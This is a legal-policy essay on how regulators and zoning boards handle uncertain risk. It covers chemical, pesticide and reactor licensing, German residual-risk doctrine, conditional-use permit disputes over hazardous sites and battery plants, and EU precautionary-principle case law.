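Suppose nobody has tested whether a solvent damages the liver, and EPA's toxicologists put the chance of an unreasonable risk at 40%. An agency could not act on that estimate under the Benzene test, but the amended Act requires EPA to act because the solvent "may present" an unreasonable risk and the information needed to determine whether it does is missing. EPA's order could ban the solvent or, for example, allow production in sealed equipment while the company runs a liver study.

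The Act does not prescribe a standard set of tests, however. A company's notice must include the safety information the company has or can reasonably obtain, which may be very little if it has never tested the chemical. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2603*, EPA can order new tests when it needs them to review a notice. Otherwise, its scientists have to use data on similar chemicals to estimate the danger. Missing data count against the company, but EPA carries out much of the safety assessment.

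### Pesticides and "imminent hazard"

Pesticide makers carry a heavier burden. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), no one can sell a pesticide until EPA registers it, and the applicant must supply the studies EPA demands. EPA may register the product only if it will do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", which include harm to people. To decide what is unreasonable, EPA considers the pesticide's economic and social benefits as well as its dangers, whereas Congress told it to leave costs out when reviewing new industrial chemicals.

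The burden stays with the manufacturer if EPA later tries to cancel the registration. EPA must first produce enough evidence to put the product's safety in doubt, and the company must then persuade the agency to keep it on the market. But the company can demand a hearing and may keep selling the product for years while the case continues.

FIFRA therefore lets EPA suspend a pesticide during the proceedings to prevent an "imminent hazard". Under the statute, a hazard is imminent if continued use during the time needed for cancellation would be likely to cause unreasonable adverse effects. (A separate clause protects endangered species.) In 1972, in a dispute over the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, the D.C. Circuit warned against limiting the term to a crisis. It held that a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two of proceedings was enough.

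Whether a risk counts as substantial depends heavily on the period chosen. If a pesticide has a 2% chance each month of causing serious harm, the chance over three months is about 6%, which few people would call substantial. Over two years it is 38%. A slow cancellation procedure therefore makes it easier to justify a suspension.

In an emergency, EPA can suspend a pesticide before the usual suspension hearing. It did so in 1979 with the herbicide 2,4,5-T, after a study associated spraying in Oregon with miscarriages. The manufacturer, Dow Chemical, sued. A federal judge in Michigan applied the same test to a shorter period, the three or four months that the hearing would take. He thought the evidence was weak and wrote that he would not have ordered the suspension himself, but he upheld it because the decision was EPA's to make.

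In August 2024, EPA used this emergency power for the first time in almost 40 years, suspending the weedkiller DCPA because exposure during pregnancy could disrupt the thyroid hormones of the fetus. EPA had asked the manufacturer for data in 2013 but did not receive the crucial thyroid study until 2022. Farmers could use DCPA in the meantime, so placing the burden of proof on the company gave the public little protection. The burden works much better before approval, when a company has to finish its tests before it can start selling.

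Other statutes grant similar emergency powers. The drug law lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend a drug at once for an "imminent hazard", but the Secretary cannot delegate that decision. For industrial chemicals, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2606* lets EPA ask a court to seize an "imminently hazardous" substance even if the agency has already reviewed it.

### What a reactor's owner has to prove

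The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows a reactor to operate only if the regulator finds that this will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate". In *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit treated the phrase as roughly equivalent to the regulator's own wording, "without undue risk", which is no more precise. The applicant must show that the reactor meets this risk threshold, and the standard of proof is "reasonable assurance".

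In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted numerical safety goals. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year at the time, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals came to an annual risk of roughly 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer.

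An applicant doesn't have to prove that its plant meets these figures, and no operating record could prove such a small probability for a new design. The NRC uses the figures mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough, and presumes that a plant that follows the rules is adequately safe. The public therefore depends on the NRC having thought of the right accidents when it wrote the rules.

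"Reasonable assurance" does not require zero risk or proof beyond reasonable doubt, a standard that the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1976. The NRC has also refused to attach a percentage to it. When the owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to run it for another 20 years, opponents wanted 95% confidence that a corroded steel shell around the reactor was still thick enough. The Commission rejected that demand in 2009, saying that reasonable assurance was a matter of technical judgement and compliance with its rules. The lack of a fixed threshold lets the NRC weigh different kinds of evidence, but makes it hard for an outsider to show that the agency has accepted too little.

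### Building first, proving later

An applicant may not have evidence of safety when it first applies. The Power Reactor Development Company lacked it in January 1956, when it asked to build a fast-neutron breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. This new type of reactor would produce more fuel than it consumed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, granted a provisional construction permit that August without a hearing, although the report from its own safety advisers was at best noncommittal. Three labour unions objected.

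After hearings, the Commission conceded that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It kept the permit in force because it had reasonable assurance, "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit", that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site. It would require stronger evidence before allowing the finished reactor to run.

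The D.C. Circuit thought the Commission needed the same safety finding at both stages, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure, and that engineers might solve open problems during construction. The company could lose everything it spent on building, and the Commission was not allowed to consider that investment when deciding on the operating licence. Even with a licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in stages, with a public hearing at each.

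Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe officials could ignore a finished reactor. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Brennan answered that courts cannot assume an agency will break the law. That is a normal presumption for a court, but it doesn't really address Douglas's concern, because an official could give weight to the investment without admitting it or even noticing.

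The company got its licence, and the reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The accident injured nobody. An agency with no investment to worry about might have licensed the reactor too, so the accident doesn't prove Douglas right.

Staged approval makes most sense when construction is harmless and produces information. For example, a reactor without fuel cannot expose anyone to radiation, and the owner can test its pumps before loading fuel. If the early stage is itself dangerous, the regulator needs good evidence before approving it.

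Investors dislike the arrangement because a refusal at the end is expensive. Since 1989 the NRC has offered a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. This also reduces the momentum problem, but the applicant needs a nearly complete design much earlier.

### Faster reactor licensing since 2024

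Congress and the President have pressed the NRC to decide faster. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for advanced-reactor applicants and required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation does not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power. For certain new reactors at or next to existing nuclear sites, it set targets of 18 months for the safety review and 25 months for a final decision.

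In May 2025 President Trump went further and ordered the NRC to adopt an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, with an exception for delays caused by the applicant, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that harm from radiation is proportional to dose. A separate order provided for the Department of Energy to authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence.

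The order does not change the statutory phrase "adequate protection", but it could still change what an applicant has to prove. If the NRC decided that very small doses do no harm, the same reactor could pass with less shielding. The effect of the 18-month deadline is harder to predict. An applicant that has not proved its case by then should in principle lose, but a regulator under orders to speed up may accept weaker evidence rather than refuse.

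### Residual risk in Germany

German courts have examined more openly how much uncertainty may remain once the applicant has done everything it reasonably can. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a nuclear licence only if the applicant had taken every precaution against damage that was necessary given existing science and technology. In 1972 officials issued a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. A farmer living within a mile of the site sued, and an administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the statute was too vague for a technology with such serious consequences.

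In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute. It reasoned that fixed safety rules would soon fall behind the science, whereas a reference to current knowledge forces officials to keep raising their standards. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be, much as Judge Wright had argued in *Ethyl* two years earlier. But the authorities could license a plant even if they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty.

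The Court reasoned that insisting on absolute certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology, so estimates based on "practical reason" had to be enough. It called the uncertainty beyond that point "residual risk", which citizens have to bear as part of living in society. Rybski notes in a chapter on residual risk that the concept has been controversial but that the Court has applied it consistently.

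In a 1985 case about a proposed reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) guarded against "practical reason" becoming an excuse to ignore any danger that experts find far-fetched. It held that precaution must cover both established dangers and possible harms that current science can neither confirm nor rule out. Officials may not simply follow the majority of experts. They must consider every scientifically tenable view and allow for uncertainty with cautious assumptions.

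The Federal Administrative Court still upheld the Wyhl permit. A lower court had stopped the project in 1977 because the design lacked a shell strong enough to contain a bursting reactor vessel. The federal court left such assessments to the licensing authority and allowed judges to check only whether the authority had investigated properly. Under the *Wyhl* rule, officials must meet a demanding standard, but a court may not substitute its own view of the risk.

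The rule can nevertheless defeat a licence, as a dispute over nuclear waste showed. In 2003 the licensing authority allowed the owner of the Brunsbüttel power station in northern Germany to store spent fuel there in up to 80 casks for 40 years. A man who lived six kilometres away argued that terrorists might crash an airliner into the store or fire armour-piercing weapons at the casks. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht held in *BVerwG 7 C 39.07* (2008) that neighbours could in principle demand protection from such attacks, and that the authority could treat an attack as residual risk only if it had investigated and assessed the danger without error. When the lower court reheard the case in 2013, it revoked the licence because the authority had not properly assessed such attacks, without requiring anyone to show that an attack was likely.

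The Kalkar reactor itself never ran. Its builders finished it in the mid-1980s, but the state government would not let it start, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991. The site is now an amusement park. Douglas had thought that no agency would accept a white elephant, but German politicians accepted a very large one. A legislature can also stop tolerating a residual risk that courts have allowed. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament sped up Germany's exit from nuclear power, and the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016) found that law largely constitutional. (Bundesverfassungsgericht is the German name of the Federal Constitutional Court.)

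### Can anyone prove a negative?

For each of these approvals, US law requires the applicant to support a limited claim with evidence of a kind that the regulator can specify. The applicant does not have to prove that the product will never cause harm, which, as companies often point out, nobody can do.

| Approval | Evidence | Limit of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | Tests by all reasonably applicable methods | Use as the label describes |
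| New chemical | What the company knows or can reasonably find out, plus any tests EPA orders | The chemical's conditions of use |
| Pesticide | Studies that EPA demands | Commonly recognised ways of using the product |
| Reactor | Design details and accident analyses | A particular design at a particular site |

The limits matter because even good tests miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, trials with 3,000 patients will miss it about three times in four. The FDA accepts this and keeps collecting reports of side effects after approval.

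The objection is much stronger when nobody knows which tests to run. In *An FDA for AI?*, which examines proposals to copy drug approval for frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out that drug regulators usually know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate its probability. Without such methods, an applicant could spend heavily on testing and still not know whether it had done enough. Requiring proof of safety would then amount to a ban, and a legislature would be more honest to enact it as a ban.

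### The cost of waiting

Official review periods are fairly short. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and then a 180-day review begins. EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical and can extend this by up to 90 more. If EPA misses its deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company still can't start production. An agency with too few staff can therefore keep a harmless chemical off the market without deciding to refuse it.

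Carpenter and Ezell attribute the main expense of approval regulation to the experiments required before the review, rather than to the agency's decision. Companies would do some of this testing anyway, since they also want to know whether their drugs work. But the regulator probably wants more evidence than a company would collect for itself, and patients have to wait while the company gathers it.

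The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter drug law of 1962 had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year. Critics replied that the number had also fallen in other countries, so the law could not explain the whole decline. It is hard to know how many people are harmed when a useful drug is delayed, because deaths the drug would have prevented are not counted as the regulator's mistakes.

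For reactors, the licensing delay is easier to separate from other delays. Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle site in Georgia and received a combined licence in February 2012. The second reactor entered service in April 2024. The licensing review took about a quarter of those 16 years, although safety rules also affected how long construction took.

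## Can a zoning board refuse a permit because an accident is possible?

Zoning codes divide a town into districts and sort the possible uses of land in each. Some uses, such as a house in a residential district, need no special permission, while others are prohibited. A third group needs a conditional use permit (some codes call it a special use permit or a special exception), which a board grants or refuses after considering the particular site. Quarries, fuel depots and battery plants often fall into this group because they may suit a district in general but be dangerous on some sites within it.

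A zoning board usually cannot refuse a permit just because an accident is possible. The applicant starts with the burden of proof, as a drug company does, but in many states, once it shows that its plans meet the criteria in the code, whoever wants a refusal has to support it with evidence. States differ so widely on how much evidence is needed that the same evidence could be enough to defeat a project in Georgia but not in Pennsylvania.

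### From one state to the next

North Carolina applies the burden of proof in strict sequence. Bond Case Briefs' *Blair Investments, LLC v. Roanoke Rapids City Council* summarises a 2013 dispute over a mobile phone tower on industrial land. The city council refused a permit, finding that the tower would "more probably than not" endanger public health or safety. The state's Court of Appeals disagreed. The planning department's report and its director's testimony had made a prima facie case for the tower, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody rebuts it. The burden then moved to the opponents, and the court held that speculation, mere opinion and "generalized fears" could not meet it, so the council lacked the evidence to support its finding.

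An applicant can also lose at the first step, before opponents have to prove anything. The same court upheld Pender County's refusal of a 2,300-acre solar farm because the developer, Coastal Pine Solar, never made a prima facie case, according to Carolina Journal's *NC Appeals Court rules again for Pender County in solar farm dispute*. The board had found the company's expert testimony inadequate, according to Carolina Journal's report on an earlier ruling in the case, *Appeals Court upholds Pender County’s rejection of 2,300-acre solar farm*.

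Objectors must prove more in Pennsylvania. They must show a high probability that the use will harm the community beyond the harm such a use normally causes. The reasoning is that the local legislature knew about the ordinary dangers of, say, a petrol station when it listed petrol stations in the code. Hazardous projects can win approval under this approach. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2020), for example, upheld permission for a gas-well site in Penn Township, subject to conditions.

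In Utah, a zoning board may refuse a permit only if reasonable conditions cannot substantially reduce the expected harm, according to the Utah Office of the Property Rights Ombudsman's *Conditional Uses*. The board must base that finding on evidence and ignore "public clamor". In *Uintah Mountain RTC v. Duchesne County* (2005), a county had refused a permit for a residential treatment centre after neighbours described concerns about similar centres elsewhere. The refusal was improper because nobody had offered evidence of a safety problem with the proposed centre.

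Wisconsin changed its law after a dispute over a 550-acre mine for the sand used in fracking. A county committee voted 7–1 for a list of conditions and then 5–3 to refuse the permit even with them. The state's Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *AllEnergy Corporation v. Trempealeau County Environment & Land Use Committee* (2017). Justice Abrahamson wrote that neighbours' statements could be substantial evidence and that meeting the specific conditions did not entitle the company to a permit. Four of the seven justices agreed with the result, but only one other justice joined her opinion.

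The legislature responded within months with Act 67. Ohm's *Conditional Use Permits and the “Substantial Evidence” Standard* quotes the act's definition of substantial evidence as "facts and information, other than merely personal preferences or speculation", that bear directly on the permit's requirements and that reasonable people would accept. The applicant must show with such evidence that it meets or will meet every requirement, and the board must support its decision with the same kind of evidence. An applicant who makes this showing is entitled to the permit, which is roughly what AllEnergy had asked the court to hold.

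Even before Act 67, Wisconsin's courts did not accept every reason a local government gave for denying a permit. Green Bay's council approved a waste-to-energy plant by ten votes to one, then withdrew the permit by seven to five because it believed the company had promised a plant without emissions or smokestacks. In *Oneida Seven Generations Corp. v. City of Green Bay* (2015), as Ohm recounts, the state's Supreme Court went through hours of recordings and found that the company had openly said there would be emissions, and that "no smokestacks" had meant no tall ones like those of a coal plant. The council's decision depended on a claim that its own records contradicted, whereas several of AllEnergy's opponents had described things they had seen.

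Georgia is at the other extreme. Its statute requires "substantial evidence", but the state's courts read this as "any evidence", a much lower standard than the phrase suggests in federal law. *Jackson County et al. v. Earth Resources, Inc* (FindLaw) is a 2006 decision about a proposed landfill. A trial judge had ordered the county to issue the permit because nobody had refuted the company's experts. The Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously reversed, holding that opponents did not need experts and that the judge should not have weighed the evidence. However, it distinguished "generalized fears" from specific concerns, such as the hundred truck trips a day that the company's own engineer expected.

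The table applies these rules to the invented ammonia store, where two equally persuasive experts disagreed about the risk, mainly because of a shared power supply. The store is assumed to meet the specific criteria in the code.

| State | What a refusal needs | Likely result for the ammonia store |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | A high probability of harm beyond what is normal for the use | Approval, because evenly matched experts do not establish a high probability |
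| North Carolina | Competent, material and substantial evidence of danger | Approval on a tie, but a board that believed the neighbours' expert could refuse |
| Utah | Harm that reasonable conditions cannot substantially reduce | Approval with a separate power supply |
| Wisconsin | Substantial evidence that the store will not meet a requirement | Approval if the company agrees to a separate power supply |
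| Georgia | Any evidence | Whatever the board prefers |

### Ethanol near Macon

Epic Midstream, a fuel company, wanted to build a railway loop in Macon-Bibb County, Georgia, where trains would unload ethanol into a pipeline. About 13 times a year, 80 tank cars would arrive and be unloaded within 24 hours, about 320 feet from the nearest home. A pipeline had leaked jet fuel in the area in the 1980s, when it had a different owner, and residents complained they still did not know how contaminated their land was. The county's planning commission rezoned the site for light industry but refused the conditional use permit.

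A trial judge ordered the commission to issue the permit, finding that the evidence did not support "any reasonable likelihood or probability of incident". The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed by two votes to one in *Macon-Bibb County Planning and Zoning Commission v. Epic Midstream, LLC* (2019). Judge Goss wrote that the trial judge had weighed the evidence when he only had to check whether there was any evidence for the commission's decision.

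There was some evidence, though most of it only confirmed that ethanol is dangerous. Nearly a hundred residents had signed a petition that mentioned fire and spills. Federal regulators had added ethanol to their list of hazardous liquids in 2015, and the commission's staff wrote that it could endanger neighbours in a derailment, spill or fire. One speaker described a derailment of ethanol cars in another state, which shows that such accidents happen but not how often, or whether an unloading loop makes them more likely. The best evidence came from Epic, which could not confirm that the tank cars would meet the newest federal rules. This concerned the proposed operation specifically, and a commission could reasonably want an answer before approving the site.

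In her dissent, Judge Brown objected that the majority would let "any modicum of speculative fear" block a lawful use of land. An engineer had testified that the unloading system was closed and a containment area would catch spills. The opponents had answered only with worries about human error. The old leak involved a different company and a different fuel. Trains already carried ethanol past the neighbourhood on the main line, and Epic had permission for the pipeline whether or not it got the loop.

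Brown is right about the leak, which gave the commission little information about Epic. Her point about the trains is weaker, since emptying about a thousand tank cars a year near people's homes creates risks that passing trains do not. Neither side estimated how likely a spill was. Because the panel was split, the decision does not bind later panels of the court.

Epic also asked for a rehearing. It offered to move the station to the southern end of the site, away from most of the houses, and to add an earth bank and more fire hydrants. The commission generally thought ethanol was still hazardous, and it refused. A board in Utah would have had to explain why those measures were not enough.

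### Trucks at Goose Creek

The evidence of danger was even weaker in a Tennessee case. Cone Oil wanted to expand a refuelling station beside an interstate highway at Goose Creek, in Williamson County. The site would handle large amounts of fuel, but the objections were about traffic, not fire. At the first hearing, in January 1995, the planning commission raised nine issues, including the thickness of the road surface, the steepness of the ramps and whether lorries would queue. Cone hired a traffic consultant, who found no safety problem. The county's expert agreed, and the commission's staff recommended approval.

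Ten residents spoke against the station at the second hearing in March. One was a county commissioner and former truck driver who feared that too many trucks would back up there. The commission's lawyer warned that the commission could not refuse the permit merely because neighbours objected. The commission refused it anyway, saying the site "could not be safely operated".

Judge Inman (1996), writing for the Tennessee Court of Appeals, upheld the refusal in *Cone Oil Co., Inc. v. Williamson County Regional Planning Commission*. He acknowledged that residents' fears and opinions are not the "material evidence" Tennessee requires. But he saw no reason the commission could not weigh the views of people with relevant experience, such as the former driver, alongside those of experts. It is hard to see what the driver's experience added. He knew how lorries queue, but the experts had studied this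 site and its expected traffic, and Inman identified no mistake in their work. A court that took its own rule about residents' fears seriously could easily have ruled for Cone.

### Turning fear into evidence

Opponents can most reliably support their fear of an accident with testimony from an expert who has studied the proposed facility. Like the neighbours' expert in the ammonia example, she can explain how an accident would happen and roughly how often. Some courts let boards refuse a permit without expert testimony, but opponents who don't offer any risk losing in states that exclude speculation, especially when the applicant's experts have answered each of their points.

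A witness with first-hand knowledge of the site can be nearly as useful. In *AllEnergy*, a couple who farmed a mile downstream reported that high water had closed the river bridge at least three times in the past year. Their report required no training in hydrology, and it was relevant because the plan put sand piles and ponds on low ground.

Accidents and injuries at other sites count as evidence if those sites are similar enough. One of AllEnergy's opponents lived near an existing sand mine and had found sand in her water softener. Another family said a daughter's asthma had grown worse near a mine and their health problems had disappeared after they moved. The sand is decent evidence of what a mine can do to a well. The family's account is weaker, since asthma has many causes, but it is still a report of something that happened. Neighbours of the proposed treatment centre in Utah also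 pointed to problems at other facilities, but they lost because nothing connected those problems with the new one.

Gaps in the applicant's case can also help opponents, as they did over the tank cars in Georgia. The number of supporters should not matter. About 368 people registered in favour of AllEnergy's mine, most by form letter, and about 38 registered against it.

Some of the objections to AllEnergy's mine would probably not count as evidence under Act 67. A resident who thinks a mine is an eyesore is expressing a personal preference, at least unless the code makes scenery a requirement. A health worker urged the county to slow down until it was sure about the health effects. Her advice may have been sensible, but it gave the county a reason to collect evidence without providing any.

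The evidence does not have to make the outcome certain. In a 2014 case Ohm describes, Wisconsin's transportation department could not say whether roads near another sand mine would be absolutely safe or unsafe, but it had found that the extra lorries would not move the roads into a different statistical range for crashes. The Court of Appeals accepted this finding as support for granting the permit.

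### Battery plants after Moss Landing

On 16 January 2025, a fire at the country's largest battery storage plant, in Moss Landing, California, sent a toxic cloud over Monterey Bay. The owner, Vistra, later dropped its plan for a similar-sized plant in Morro Bay, according to Firehouse's *Plans for Oceanfront Battery Storage Plant Dropped After Moss Landing, CA, Blaze* (2025). Opponents of battery plants elsewhere could now cite the fire.

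How far the Moss Landing fire is evidence against a new battery plant depends on how similar the two plants are. The part of Moss Landing that burned held nickel-based batteries packed into an old turbine hall. Many newer plants use lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are less prone to runaway overheating, and keep them in separate outdoor containers. *States are counting on battery farms. Some towns don't want them* (Alex Brown, 2026) reports that fire safety has improved but that some communities remain wary. At a hearing in Indiana, a developer's representative brought up Moss Landing himself, and Energy-Storage.news covered his presentation under the heading "Blueprint for how not to build a battery storage project". County officials still rejected the plan.

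Boards sometimes give a reason other than fire. In Rockingham, Virginia, residents worried about a fire and its effects on their water supply, but the supervisors refused the permit because the project did not fit the county's comprehensive plan, as Energy-Storage.news reported. A conflict with a plan is much easier to defend in court than a feared accident, so the speculation rule may sometimes change the reason a board gives without changing its decision. In Manassas, Virginia, the city rejected five large battery units after fire officials testified about the hypothetical risk to nearby homes, according to Heatmap. But Manassas was deciding whether to install the batteries for its own use, so it needed no special evidence to reject them.

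Courts have decided several battery disputes since Moss Landing, mostly on grounds other than fire. The most relevant ruling for a board worried about accidents is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's July 2026 decision on a solar farm with battery storage in Petersham. The permit needed a unanimous vote, and one of the three board members voted no, mainly because of tree-clearing and the town's character. State law protects solar projects and related structures from local restrictions except where "necessary to protect the public health, safety or welfare". According to the National Law Review's *Sunpin v. Petersham*, the court required a board to show why refusing a specific project on a specific site is necessary, and said it cannot rely on hypothetical harms. Mondaq's *SJC's Sunpin Decision* points out that the court set no objective standard. A board with a good study of how smoke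 would spread from the site might still be able to refuse.

Two New York rulings that month also went against local officials. Yorktown's zoning board had refused a five-megawatt battery plant under the usual test for a variance, an exception to the zoning code. That test requires the owner to show that the code causes unnecessary hardship. Legal 500's *What Yorktown ESS Means For New York Battery Energy Storage Sites* (2026) reports that a judge annulled the refusal because the board should have used a more flexible test for public utilities. The judge sent the case back without approving the plant. On Long Island, Suffolk County had withheld a permit for a plant in Holtsville, mainly to protect drinking water from hazardous liquids on the site. Harrington (2026), in *State court orders permit for Holtsville battery plant*, reports that a judge ordered the county to issue the permit because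 the county's code exempted the plant's tanks. The county has appealed.

Opponents have also won in court. In October 2025, a Los Angeles judge held that the county had broken its own zoning law by approving a battery plant in Acton, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules LA County violated zoning with Acton battery project*. In Washington State, the Thurston County Hearing Examiner approved a 5.4-megawatt plant subject to conditions in *Findings, Conclusions, and Decision on Reconsideration* (2026).

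### Property rights and local prejudice

Without a rule about evidence, a landowner could satisfy every requirement in the code and still be refused a permit because enough neighbours came to the hearing. The owner may have bought the land because the code listed the use. A board that hears a single application also acts much like a court, so it has to decide on facts about that application. A town council writing a general ordinance has far more freedom to act on residents' fears. Nearly 100 municipalities in New York had adopted moratoria on battery plants by early 2026, as Legal 500 notes, and none had to prove that a particular plant would catch fire.

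The rule also protects people whom neighbours do not want nearby. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Texas city's refusal of a special use permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The city had relied partly on the fears of nearby property owners, and the Court held that negative attitudes and unsubstantiated fears could not justify treating the home differently from other shared housing. A rule that let boards act on vague fears about batteries but not about people would be difficult to apply, because neighbours can present nearly any dislike as a safety concern.

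A battery plant makes electricity slightly more reliable for people across a region, while the people next door bear most of the risk from a fire. The neighbors therefore have far more reason to attend the hearing than people elsewhere in the region.

### Accidents with no local record

The rule works worst for accidents that are rare and severe. Suppose a type of gas store has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 200 people (the figures are invented). If 300 such stores have operated for ten years, the chance that none has had the accident is about 74%, so the neighbours will probably have no past accident to show the board. Yet the expected toll at each store is one death every 50 years, the same as at a quarry whose lorries kill one person every 50 years. The quarry's opponents could probably support their case with ordinary crash statistics. This may help explain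 why traffic appears so often in these cases, even when the applicant wants to handle fuel.

A long clean record at the site itself can be misleading too. A fertiliser plant in West, Texas, began operating in 1962, and in 2013 a fire there set off an explosion that killed 15 people.

Pennsylvania's test is especially awkward for unlikely but deadly accidents. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 will never be highly probable, however many people it would kill. Objectors could try to prove to a high probability that the *risk* is unusually large, much as an agency can under the Benzene test, but they would need a good risk study. They would also have to show that the risk exceeds what is normal for the use. That requirement makes sense for petrol stations, which legislators understand, but less sense for a new technology that falls under an old category. In Oregon, a developer applied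 to build a battery plant on farmland as a "utility facility". The county refused, but the state land-use board reversed that decision (Bassham, 2026). Legislators who wrote such a category before large battery plants existed cannot have weighed the danger of a battery fire.

New technologies can also do harm in ways nobody anticipated. After a 2023 fire at a battery plant in East Hampton, New York, officials found the industrial chemical PFPrA in nearby drinking-water wells. Legal 500 reports that the state's preliminary analysis attributed the chemical to a fire-suppression agent that had mixed with the firefighters' water, not to the batteries. If a neighbour had predicted this at a permit hearing in 2020, the board would probably have dismissed it as speculation, but opponents of similar plants can now cite the accident as evidence.

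A town can reduce the problem by adding safety requirements to its code. If the code requires a study of how far toxic gas would spread in the worst credible fire, and a design that keeps the gas away from homes, an applicant with a poor study fails at the first step and the neighbours do not have to prove anything. New York released stricter fire-safety codes for battery plants in January 2026, and the town of Brookhaven is considering a containment requirement because of the contaminated water in East Hampton, according to Harrington. Brookhaven's proposal responds to a past accident, but a code can do little about a hazard that nobody has identified.

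## How far does the precautionary principle let a regulator refuse?

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself bar action against a serious threat. It appears in the EU treaties, in international declarations and in the planning law of several countries. It seems well suited to opponents of a hazardous project, who often lose at zoning hearings because nobody has yet proved the danger they fear. Courts have mostly read the principle more narrowly than some campaigners and critics, who take it to mean that a regulator may refuse anything whose safety is in doubt. Courts accept much less than proof of harm, but they still require evidence of a threat, and how much they require depends largely on the statute they are applying.

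### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, ranks three of them by strictness. The weak version is Principle 15 of the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

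The Rio wording rules out the argument that officials must wait for proof. It does not require them to refuse anything, and it leaves open who has the burden of proof. It also covers only serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures. Sixteen years earlier, in *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit had reached much the same position on leaded petrol without naming the principle.

Kaivanto's example of the strong version is the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, does not mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. An even stronger version from 2002 would prevent a risky activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that, read literally, this requires 100% proof,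 which is more than a criminal court needs for a murder conviction.

No new technology could pass the strongest version of the precautionary test, which requires certainty that it is harmless, because no amount of testing or safe operation rules out harm completely. A legislature can put the burden of proof on the proponent without demanding certainty, as drug law does.

### An antibiotic in animal feed

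European farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union withdrew its authorisation for four of these drugs, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that doctors would lose a whole class of related medicines, the streptogramins. Nobody had proved such a link when the Council acted, according to the court press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

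Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes the evidence on virginiamycin. Denmark banned the drug first, relying on a report by its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that doctors might need them later. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish data in July 1998. It found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats to show that resistance could spread. The committee replied that the experiment contained nothing new, but the Council still banned the drug.

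Pfizer sued, complaining that the Council was pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons. It first asked the court to suspend the ban during the case. According to a 1999 press release from the European Court of Justice, the judge refused because he could not rule out that resistance would spread, which would have very serious consequences.

In September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*. On the same day it applied the same principles in a companion case about another of the four drugs, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). Under the precautionary principle as *Alpharma* explains it, authorities may act before a risk is fully apparent and without conclusive evidence that it is real. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, "founded on mere conjecture". The scientific data available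 at the time must adequately support the risk. Authorities also may not insist on zero risk, because no one can prove scientifically that an additive carries no danger now or in future.

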